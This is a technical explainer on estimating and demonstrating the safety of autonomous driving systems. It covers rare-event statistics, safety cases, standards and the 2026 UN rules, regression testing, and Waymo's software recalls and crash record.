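| A rate similar to the human one, measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion.

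Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. That almost equals the first figure in the table, which assumes no deaths. However, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a federal crash report from September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after being hit by another vehicle. Counting just that death puts the upper limit at about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, above the human rate in RAND's report. Leaving it out because the Waymo car was struck from behind gives 1.1. A team therefore has to define a failure before it starts to count. Clubic reports that Waymo still has too few miles to give separate statistics for fatal crashes.

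More frequent events are easier to measure. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes a study by a research institute of US insurers that found 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The study covered about 50 million miles and therefore about 64 crashes, enough to determine the rate to within roughly 25%. But the results differed between places, and in Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

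### Importance sampling

Engineers can reduce the number of runs by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. In importance sampling, each failure counts with a weight:

estimated failure probability = (1/*n*) × sum over failed runs of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of scenario *x* on the road and *q*(*x*) its probability in the tests. Suppose that a team runs 10,000 encounters, half of them in low sun.

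| Light | Share on the road | Share in the tests | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 2% | 50% | 0.04 | 200 | 8.0 |
| Other | 98% | 50% | 1.96 | 1 | 2.0 |

The weighted total is 10 failures in 10,000 runs, which gives the correct failure rate of 0.1%. The unweighted rate is 2%, which is twenty times too high.

The reduction in runs is modest here, since plain random sampling would need about 24,000 for the same accuracy. Most of the remaining error comes from the rare failures in other light, each of which is weighted 49 times as heavily as a failure in low sun.

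Concentrating the tests even more can make the estimate less accurate. If 99% of the runs had low sun, the team would probably see about 396 failures there and none among the 100 runs in other light. It would then estimate a failure rate of 0.08%, which is a fifth too low, and the large number of failures would make the result look precise. The team has to do enough runs in every condition where failures contribute noticeably to the total, including conditions it expects to be safe.

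### Subset simulation

Subset simulation divides one very rare event into a series of more common ones. It needs a margin, such as the smallest gap to the pedestrian less the required 1 m. With 1,000 samples at each level, it works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 scenarios from the distribution of operating conditions, run them and record the margins.
2. Keep the 100 scenarios with the smallest margins. The largest of these margins becomes the threshold.
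3. From each kept scenario, make a chain of nine more by small random changes. Accept a change outright if the new scenario is at least as common on the road as the old one. If it is half as common, accept it half the time, and so on.
4. Run each accepted scenario. If its margin is above the threshold, go back to the previous scenario and count that one again.
5. Return to step 2 with the resulting 1,000 scenarios. Stop when at least 100 of them are failures.

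Unlike an ordinary search, steps 3 and 4 keep the scenarios in proportion to how often they occur among encounters below the threshold.

If the sixth level contains 100 failures, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. The first level takes 1,000 runs and the other five take at most 900 each, because they each reuse 100 earlier results. The total is at most 5,500 runs, or about 15 hours at ten seconds per run.

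An engineer can compare this with plain sampling using the relative variance, which is the square of the typical percentage error. If the samples are independent, each level contributes (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009, so six levels give 0.054. Plain sampling with *n* runs has a relative variance of about 1/(*n* × 10⁻⁶), so it needs 18.5 million runs to reach 0.054.

But scenarios in a chain resemble one another, so 1,000 of them provide less information than 1,000 independent ones. If this quadruples the variance at each of the last five levels, the total becomes 0.009 + 5 × 0.036 = 0.189.

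| Assumption | Typical error | Plain runs needed for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All samples independent | 23% | 18.5 million |
| Variance quadrupled at the last five levels | 43% | 5.3 million |
| The same, with the errors at all six levels in the same direction | 104% | 0.9 million |

Even in the last row, subset simulation needs about 170 times fewer runs. The error of 104% is large, but it may be acceptable if the requirement allows 10⁻⁴.

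The method depends on the margin shrinking gradually as scenarios approach a failure. This suits the braking software, but a network's failures can lie in small, scattered regions that the chains never enter. The estimate would then be too low, with no warning. An engineer can repeat the procedure from different random starts, but the results can agree closely even if every run missed the same region.

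Song and colleagues review a method of this type by Ji and colleagues (2025). It starts from recorded traffic in which one car follows another.

### Traffic trained to cause trouble

On a long drive, danger often depends on a series of decisions by other road users. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, trained the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres and then corrected for how rare those manoeuvres are. MORLOT also trains traffic to cause violations, but it does not make this correction, so its results cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

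The weight of a drive is the product of the weights of all its altered decisions. Suppose a driver cuts in with probability 0.001 on the road and 0.5 in the test. A cut-in has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and a decision not to cut in has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. If the test alters 20 decisions and the driver never cuts in, the drive has a weight of about a million. A single crash in such a drive would outweigh all the other results.

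Feng and colleagues therefore changed the traffic's behaviour only at critical moments and left it natural the rest of the time, when the weight is 1. They also removed uneventful moments from the training data, so the program learned from the few that affect safety. They tested a real automated car on closed tracks, with simulated vehicles around it, and report that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic. The result still depends on how accurately their model of natural driving estimates the probability of each manoeuvre.

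### Adding what engineers already believe

A Bayesian estimate combines test results with a prior, a probability distribution that represents what engineers believed before the tests. Littlewood and Strigini show how little a clean record adds for someone who starts from complete ignorance. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 99% chance of surviving the next ten hours but only a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000.

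A stronger prior gives a stronger result, but it's hard to justify a complete distribution. Conservative Bayesian methods ask for less. The engineer states one belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters", and calculates with the least favourable distribution that fits it. If *θ* is the confidence in that belief, *a* the failure probability it refers to, and *b* the higher one that the team wants to rule out, then after *n* clean tests

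confidence that the failure probability is at most *b* = *θ*(1 − *a*)ⁿ / (*θ*(1 − *a*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ)

The table uses *a* = 1 in 10,000 and *b* = 1 in 1,000.

| Confidence before testing | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 70% | 2,329 |
| 90% | 830 |

The simple bound requires 3,000 runs. An engineer who is 90% sure needs just over a quarter of that, but one who is only 50% sure needs more than 3,000.

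The 90% figure needs its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects, someone who began with no opinion should give the next project a probability of success of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes would give 90%, but only if the company knew that all eight products had met the target and that the new one was developed in the same way. Few companies have such records. Retraining a network on different data may be enough to make the new product too different from the old ones.

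### Separate estimates for each situation

*CUBICS*, a method for learned components, keeps a separate Bayesian estimate for each combination of conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tried it with a neural network that detects people and other objects in street images. With their standard prior, the formulas are

estimated detection rate = (people detected + 1) / (people shown + 2)

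uncertainty = 2 / (people shown + 2)

| Situation | People shown | People detected | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The weakness in fog does not show in the overall figure because so few people appear in those images. Herd and colleagues conclude that fog at dawn or dusk calls for more testing, or for keeping the system out of such conditions. The 22 results already point to a real weakness, because if they were independent, the detection rate would probably lie between about 10% and 44%. However, several of the people may appear in the same image, which would make the evidence weaker.

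If the car is unsure which situation it is in, the method splits each result among the possible situations. For example, if rain is 80% likely, a missed person adds 0.8 of a failure to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. The method then weights the situations by how often they occur. For people, this gives the same 65.3% as the overall count but with 21 times the uncertainty, partly because the method also accounts for doubt about how common each situation is.

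These figures come from single images and give a distant, half-hidden person the same weight as one directly in front of the car, so they are not collision rates. Each added condition also multiplies the number of situations, so many would contain hardly any data and their estimates would depend mostly on the prior. For example, the foggy night images contained only one truck. The network missed it, but the formula still gives a detection rate of 33%.

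### How the estimate can go wrong

**The distribution may be wrong.** In the low-sun example, tripling the share of low sun multiplied the failure probability by 2.6 with no change to the car. Comparisons with human drivers have the same weakness. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that it hardly ever snows where Waymo collected its data, and that the comparison leaves out motorways and does not adjust for the time of day. Engineers should recalculate the estimate with several plausible distributions and report the worst result.

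**The model may leave something out.** Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves something the simulator cannot show, such as a pedestrian carrying a large mirror, and the car fails in half of these. These failures alone have a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. If subset simulation gives 10⁻⁶ for everything else, the true total is about 50 times the estimate, and running more simulations would not reveal the error.

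Errors in the simulator or test oracle have a similar effect. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that confidence was therefore limited more by doubts about the test equipment and the oracle than by the number of tests. If an oracle overlooks half of all failures at random, 3,000 clean runs support only the claim that the system fails in fewer than 1 in 500 runs.

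Even a small chance that an analysis is wrong can greatly increase the expected failure rate. Suppose that an analysis gives a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious error and the true rate is 10⁻⁴. The average over both possibilities is about 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the calculated rate. In a 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini described expensive analyses of very unlikely accidents as "so often wrong", so 1% may be too low.

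The tests may depend on one another. If a team creates 3,000 runs by making ten slightly different versions of 300 scenes, the ten versions of each scene may all pass or fail together. The runs could then provide as little evidence as 300 tests, which can support only a failure rate of 1 in 100. Engineers can reduce this dependence by randomly selecting a new street, pedestrian and lighting condition for every run. With recorded drives, they can count each whole drive or street as one test.

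**The software may change during the count.** Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system. Engineers can add the old version's failure-free hours to the new count only if they have evidence that the change did no harm. Waymo's total spans years of development, from 2019 to June 2026. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service to fix how its cars operate around construction sites.

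Restarting the count after each failure can also mislead. Suppose the true failure probability is 1 in 1,000 and the team's repairs have no effect. Each new series of 3,000 runs has a 5% chance of finishing without a failure, so the team has a 51% chance of seeing at least one such series in 14 attempts. The team should report every attempt, including those that ended in a failure.

Frequent updates leave little time to test each version. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night covers about 73,000 hours a month. If the maker releases new software every month and treats each version as a new system, a month without failures is evidence that the failure rate is below about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That limit is about 4,000 times the 10⁻⁸ in the earlier example.

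## Using test results in a safety case and repeating the tests after changes

A manufacturer that cannot demonstrate a very low failure rate through road tests alone has to combine them with simulations, timing measurements and analysis. It does this in the safety case, which states a claim about the system in a particular use, divides that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. A test result supports such a claim only if assumptions that the test did not check also hold.

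### From 3,000 clean runs to a claim about a car

Suppose the maker of the braking car wants to claim that, on dry city streets at up to 50 km/h, the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian visible from 20 m away, where a failure means not stopping at least 1 m short of the pedestrian. Its engineers have run 3,000 randomly drawn simulated encounters without a failure, which is enough to support that bound at 95% confidence. This result is for a simulated car, and five more steps are needed to connect it to the real one.

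| Step in the argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters | 3,000 clean runs | The runs are independent, and each condition is as common in them as on the streets |
| The test oracle notices failures | It flagged all 50 collisions that engineers planted | Real failures resemble the planted ones |
| The real car detects people and brakes as the simulated one does | Track runs with a dummy, compared with simulations of the same runs | The simulator is just as accurate in conditions the track crew could not create |
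| Braking starts within 0.3 seconds | Timing from camera to brake signal on the car's own control unit, under full load | No street loads the processor more heavily |
| The system is active only on dry streets | Tests in which rain starts during a drive | The car recognises every road that is too wet |
| The cars on sale run the tested version | Matching version numbers for the software and the network | Nobody retrains or compresses the network after the tests |

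The third step can tolerate some error. The simulated car needs 16.2 m to stop and has 19 m before it breaks the 1 m limit, so the real stopping distance could be 17% longer than the simulated one without changing the result at 20 m. The last step has no such margin, because if someone compressed the network after the 3,000 runs, the tested network would differ from the compressed one.

If a team is 95% sure of each of the six steps, and its doubts about them are independent, it can be only about 74% sure that all six hold.

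Reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons why a step in the safety argument might fail even though its evidence is true. For example, the track crew may have tested only at noon, while the simulator renders low sun poorly. The manufacturer can add track runs in the evening, exclude low sun from the claim, or record the doubt as unresolved and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

### AMLAS: an argument for the learned component

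AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, is a method for building the part of the safety case that covers a learned component. Each of its six stages ends with a piece of the written argument.

| Stage | What the team does | In the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which of the system's safety requirements the component must help to meet | The network must report pedestrians early enough for the car to stop |
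| 2. Requirements | Turns these into measurable limits on performance and robustness | A limit on how often the network misses three images in a row within 20 m, in low sun as well |
| 3. Data | Checks that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and divides them into three sets | City streets, with wheelchair users and people in work clothes |
| 4. Learning | Trains versions of the component and compares them on the internal test data | Choosing one network from several candidates |
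| 5. Verification | Tests the chosen version on data its developers have not seen, and may add formal proofs | Miss rates for each kind of light and clothing |
| 6. Deployment | Tests the component inside the complete system and plans how to monitor it | Simulated and track runs with the real control unit |

Test results enter the argument in the last three stages, but they aren't all equally strong evidence. Developers may run the internal tests hundreds of times and keep the version with the highest score, so that score is partly luck. Verification data don't have this problem until the team uses them to make a change. If the developers retrain the network because it fails on images of cyclists pushing their bicycles, they need new images of such cyclists to check whether the retraining worked.

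AMLAS specifies what a team should argue but not how much evidence is enough. SMIRK's developers, for instance, had to choose their own threshold for correct detections.

### What approval regimes accept

Under older standards for conventional software, assessors judge testing largely by the methods engineers used. IEC 61508 and, for cars, ISO 26262 recommend techniques more strongly as the safety integrity level rises, and both strongly recommend MC/DC at their highest levels. The aviation standard DO-178C also calls for engineers to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and to the tests that check it.

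A maker can meet all of these demands for the brake controller but, for the network, only in the code that does the arithmetic, because no engineer can trace the requirement "detect a person in a wheelchair" to particular weights. Newer documents therefore specify other evidence.

| Standard or regime | Test evidence it asks for | What it leaves open for a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, general industry | Tests and code coverage suited to the integrity level | How to judge behaviour that comes from data |
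| ISO 26262, cars | Tests of each requirement, fault injection, code coverage and a safety case | Failures without a fault |
| ISO 21448, cars | Tests in known hazardous scenarios and a search for unknown ones | The acceptable rate, which the maker sets and justifies |
| ISO/PAS 8800, cars | An assurance argument that covers the data, the training and the finished component | The measures and limits |
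| DO-178C, aircraft | Tests traced to requirements, with MC/DC for the most critical software | Any trace from requirements to weights |
| European aviation guidance | "Learning assurance": checks of data and training, then tests on independent data and on the final hardware | Fully autonomous systems, in the 2024 issue |
| EN 50129, railway signalling | A safety case that an independent assessor reviews | How to test a network |
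| US medical-device rules | Performance on independent data that represent the intended patients | Limits, which depend on the device |

ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 complement ISO 26262. A carmaker needs all three for the braking car, because a memory fault, glare and a gap in the training data can each lead to the same collision. For systems that take over the driving, ISO/TS 5083 (2025) adds guidance on design, testing and the period after sale. BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems* covers only automation levels 3 and 4, where the driver does not have to watch the road while the system is on.

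A railway safety case lists conditions that the operator must observe, which suits learned components. For example, a supplier could write that there is no evidence that a camera system operates safely in snow.

US medical regulators address updates most directly. A maker can submit a change control plan with the device, describing the intended changes, the tests each new version must pass, and the risks of changing the device. The maker may then release versions that stay within the plan without submitting a new application. Because the pass marks are set before the new version's results are known, there is no temptation to adjust them afterwards.

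Other industries may get more help from ISO/IEC TS 22440, which covers functional safety and AI systems in general. Part 3, which gives examples of application, is a committee draft, and comments on it closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). The draft can still change, so a maker can learn from it but cannot yet claim to comply with a published specification.

### The UN rules on automated driving

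On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving systems, which do all of the driving in at least some conditions. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), each country in that group decides whether to write it into national law.

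The binding regulation is not yet in force. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a shorter estimate of roughly a month.

Neither text applies to the braking car as long as a person drives it. If the maker turned the car into a driverless taxi, the maker would have four main duties.

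The maker must run a documented safety management system to find and control risks, from development to use on the road. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the system includes regular independent audits, both internal and external. The duty extends to suppliers, so it applies when a carmaker buys a trained detector from another company.

The maker has to show that its simulation tools are accurate enough for how it uses them, and that it understands their limits. The authority examines this evidence and can ask for demonstrations or more tests. The draft also required makers to document the qualifications of the people running the simulations.

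The rules require validation by virtual, track and real-world testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), so simulation alone is not enough. The authority may also run its own confirmatory tests. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the working papers (2026) describes proposed guidance that would let the assessor choose scenarios inside, at the edge of or outside the operating conditions. If the system were in a collision during these tests or the maker's road tests, the maker would have to find the root cause and, if the system contributed, show before approval how it had dealt with the problem.

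After approval, the maker monitors its vehicles in service, promptly notifies the authority of critical events, and regularly reports on wider trends. Each vehicle must also store safety-related data so investigators can reconstruct what happened.

The working papers also include a European Commission proposal for the guidance on coverage. It lists four things to examine together: the operating environment, the system's driving abilities, the types of scenario and the traffic rules. It adds that none of them reliably documents coverage by itself.

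Monitoring can also use warning signs that appear before a crash. The European Commission presented a study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes at an October 2026 meeting (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The gap to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and the time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving 88% of the time. These measures suit rear-end crashes better than events such as an illegal turn onto an empty road, where every gap may look safe.

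### Why the rules contain so few pass marks

The UN rules require a system to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful person. They also state that its driving "shall not cause a collision". They set no maximum failure rate, no stopping distance and no list of scenarios that every vehicle must pass. At a March 2026 session reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria.

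Fixed pass marks work for narrower functions such as automatic emergency braking. For these systems, UN Regulation No. 152 prescribes speeds at which a car approaches a pedestrian dummy and the highest permitted impact speed for each. A driverless taxi also has to merge, give way, obey police officers and pull over for ambulances, and no list of track tests covers every combination of these. If the list were public, a manufacturer could also train its network on the listed scenarios, and a pass would then be weak evidence of how the taxi handles other scenarios.

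HORIBA MIRA (2023) and its partners, including the University of York, advised the British government against prescriptive approval of low-speed automated vehicles because the technology was changing quickly and no standard method of safety assurance existed. A safety case instead lets each maker justify its own methods.

Critics answer that such freedom makes the standard hard to enforce. Consumer Reports (2026) calls the comparison with a careful driver insufficient without objective criteria. It wants an independent assessor to review each safety case, since otherwise the maker alone would decide whether its vehicle is safe enough. It also asks makers to report the miles their systems drive, because a crash count means little without the mileage.

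The industry shares the first complaint. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, supported adopting the global text but objected that nobody can yet measure the careful-driver standard. It added that the text requires makers to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without specifying how many scenarios are sufficient. It also argued that a flat ban on causing collisions does not allow for blocked sensors, unpredictable road users or the physical limits of braking.

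The two groups disagree about who should check the safety case. The Alliance opposes a review before sale in the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles, and says that no country has the technical capacity for reviews this deep. It also calls the simulation requirements too prescriptive and wants assessors to examine whether the outputs are credible rather than what credentials the staff hold. The evidence on simulators supports examining the outputs, since comparing simulated with physical runs exposed errors that no list of qualifications would reveal. But a shortage of skilled assessors doesn't make an unchecked safety case more reliable, so it is a reason to train more assessors.

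The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) suggests a target for fully automated vehicles of one death in ten million hours of operation, but lets the manufacturer justify another measure. In its comments on the draft, the European Transport Safety Council argued that authorities should set the acceptable level of risk. It also wanted track tests designed to check whether a vehicle anticipates danger, because an ordinary road drive may never present a suitable situation. A published target would make safety cases easier to compare, though supporting this one by driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death.

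Officials have already started work on revisions. In October 2026, British officials listed requirements in the binding text without a matching assessment, and assessments without a matching requirement. Japan proposed a review of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does the whole driving task, because investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its root cause. Such failures would make it hard to meet the proposed duty to explain every test collision.

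### Choosing tests to repeat after an update

A safety case describes one version of a system, so after each update engineers need to check which evidence still applies. The tests they repeat are called regression tests because they check whether things that used to work still do.

When conventional code changes, engineers can rerun only the tests that execute the altered lines and the modules connected to them. Retraining a network makes all its earlier test results out of date, so the team must repeat every test and can choose only the order.

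Predicting which tests will fail can help decide which to run first. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* describes SDC-Scissor, a tool that predicts from a test's description whether the simulated car will fail, and skips tests predicted to pass. Its best model caught 80% of the failing tests, and the tool avoided half of the unnecessary ones. This is useful during daily development, but the model misses one failing test in five, so its predictions don't justify skipping tests before a release.

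A practical set of regression tests for the braking car would contain:

- every scenario in which an earlier version failed
- scenarios that earlier versions passed narrowly, because a small change can turn them into failures
- tests of each condition in the safety case, such as low sun or a child
- a new random sample from the operating conditions, which developers cannot have trained on

The margin by which a test passes deserves as much attention as whether it passes. If an update lengthens the delay before braking from 0.3 to 0.35 seconds, the car stops 3.1 m short of the pedestrian instead of 3.8 m. The test still passes, but after a few more updates like this the car would not stop in time.

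### Comparing two versions

Comparing the old and new versions' results on each scenario gives more information than comparing their overall failure rates. For example, a team that retrains the network with more night-time images can run both versions on the same 10,000 scenarios and check which results changed.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 9,955 | 5 |
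| **Old version fails** | 15 | 25 |

On the same 10,000 scenarios, the old version failed 40 times and the new one 30 times. Their results differed in 20 scenarios, of which 15 failed only with the old version and 5 only with the new one. If the update had made no overall difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. If each version had been tested on a separate sample of 10,000 scenarios, a difference of ten failures could easily be chance.

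The five new failures still need attention. If all five show children in daylight, the update has replaced one danger with another, which the improved total does not show. The team should first repeat each of the 20 scenarios several times, because a flaky simulator can produce different results for two identical versions.

Random scenarios may contain few such differences. CoCoMagic, the method that Yousefizadeh and colleagues developed for comparing successive versions of a driving system, searches for them. It uses metamorphic relations and works as follows:

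1. Create one population of driving scenarios and another of changes to them, such as an added pedestrian.
2. Combine a scenario with a change, and run both versions of the system with and without the change.
3. Measure how badly each version violates the relation. The score is the difference between the two.
4. Evolve both populations towards higher scores, while constraints keep the scenes realistic.

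Suppose the relation requires a car travelling at 50 km/h to slow by at least 5 km/h when a pedestrian appears at the roadside. The old version slows to 42 km/h, which satisfies the relation. The new version slows only to 49 km/h, which is 4 km/h short of the required reduction, so the score is 4, even if neither version hits anyone.

In an experiment with InterFuser in CARLA, CoCoMagic found up to 287% more distinct, severe differences between versions than the search methods it was compared with. It also helps engineers identify the conditions in which the versions differ. However, each combination takes four simulations. Because two equally bad versions score zero, the method can show that an update made the car worse in some situation, but not that either version is safe.

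### Building scenarios from failure records

Crash reports and incident records can supply test situations that nobody thought to include. Parashar and Fan built scenarios from clusters of US crash reports, and these are better suited to filling these gaps than to estimating a failure rate. A team can run all the scenarios on every new version to see whether it repeats a known kind of crash.

An incident record rarely contains everything a simulator needs. It may state that a car hit a pedestrian at dusk while turning, without giving the person's speed or clothing. Engineers have to fill in the missing details, and they should try many plausible values rather than guess one. They should also withhold some of the resulting variants from the developers. If the team trains the network on all of them, passing the tests later may show only that the network has learned those scenes.

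A collision involving Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, illustrates the method. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car stopped on 8 May 2026 when a police officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, and the car moved off and hit another vehicle. A regression scenario could vary how long the officer is hidden, from half a second to ten seconds, and the size of the crossing vehicles. The test would require the car to stay still until someone signals it to go. A test on single images could not expose this failure, because the car has to retain the signal while the officer is hidden.

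### Waymo's recalls and its crash record

That collision led to one of several recalls of Waymo's software. Since the company owns its taxis, it usually carries out a recall by sending them an update.

| Problem | First response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Cars stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing | Update in November 2025, recall in December | More violations in 2025 and 2026 |
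| On 20 April 2026, an empty car slowed for a flooded lane but drove into it | Tighter weather limits and new map data the same day, then a recall of 3,791 vehicles | A permanent fix was still in development in May |
| From early April 2026, cars entered closed freeway construction zones more than a dozen times | Freeway driving restricted in May, update from 16 June | Freeway driving resumed on 25 June and stopped again in November |
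| A car forgot a police officer's signal to stop | Update from mid-September to 6 November 2026 | Recall filed on 19 November |

The school-bus case is the clearest example of a problem that continued after a fix. The recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, says that the affected vehicles had already received the new software. But the school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least five violations after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that federal investigators are also examining an incident from January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual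 traffic control* says that most of the violations under review came after Waymo deployed its fix.

These violations do not show which tests Waymo ran. The update may have corrected the cars' behavior in some circumstances but not others, or the simulated buses may have differed from real ones in a way that affected that behavior. In either case, the cars did not always stay stopped for school buses on the road, so a safety case claiming that they did would have needed revision after the first new violation.

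The freeway problem also returned, at least in a similar form. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the first series of incidents happened because the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. AutoSpies counts 11 further incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. California then banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* calls the later problem similar to the earlier one, but the causes may differ.

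IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) reports that the software recognised the flood hazard and slowed the car, but still let it enter the water. Such a run would pass a detection test, so engineers also have to test how the whole vehicle behaves.

Waymo's crash record is nevertheless good. The company says its cars have 80% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers, and the insurers' study described earlier found 68% fewer crashes overall. The recalls do not contradict these figures, which count only crashes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, and a car can illegally pass a school bus without hitting anything.

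The incident rate also depends on whether it is calculated per trip or per encounter with the hazard. In May, Waymo reported more than half a million trips a week, which would be about 2.9 million trips in the 40 days of closed-lane incidents. Eleven incidents would then be about one per 260,000 trips. But most trips don't involve a closed freeway lane. If the cars encountered one 3,000 times in that period, the rate would be about one incident per 270 encounters. A safety case for these taxis therefore needs separate claims for school buses, closed lanes, floods and police officers, each with its own count of encounters.
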